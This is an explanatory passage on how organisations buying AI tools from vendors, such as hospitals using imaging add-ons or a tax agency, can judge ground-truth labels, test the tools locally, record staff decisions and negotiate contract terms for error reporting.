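Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that their findings apply mainly to organisations with a say in how developers build the system. These can include organisations that buy from a vendor. The tax agency did so, and its staff could still tell the developers how tax collection worked and what the records meant. A hospital that installs a finished product usually can't do this.

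The lung and breast cancer tools were add-ons to the hospital's imaging software. Under the American rules in force at the time, an approved tool could not keep learning from its users, and each new version needed further approval. A radiologist who discovered a systematic error could stop relying on the tool in such cases but couldn't correct the error. Vendors may also keep parts of a system secret. When Ehsan and colleagues tried to document how Kuro worked, they couldn't examine some of its decision mechanisms because outside suppliers had provided them. They left those entries blank, which at least showed the company the gaps in its knowledge of Kuro.

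*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) advises managers buying AI tools to look beyond performance reports and ask where the ground truth, the labels treated as correct answers, came from. For a breast cancer tool, a manager might ask whether the labels came from biopsies or from one radiologist's opinion, and whether that radiologist had seen the patient's earlier images.

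A buyer can then take several steps that don't require access to the model. It can test the tool on its own cases, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model. Its staff should agree beforehand on what counts as a right answer, or they may debate this only after the results disappoint them, as the radiology managers did. The buyer can also watch how its staff work before installing the tool, and give them a place to record why they accepted or rejected its advice.

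A buyer can't make the vendor act on what the buyer's staff discover unless the contract requires it. The contract could require the vendor to respond to reported errors and announce updates early enough for the buyer to repeat its tests. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small organisation that subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot probably can't, and will have to adapt its procedures to what the vendor supplies.
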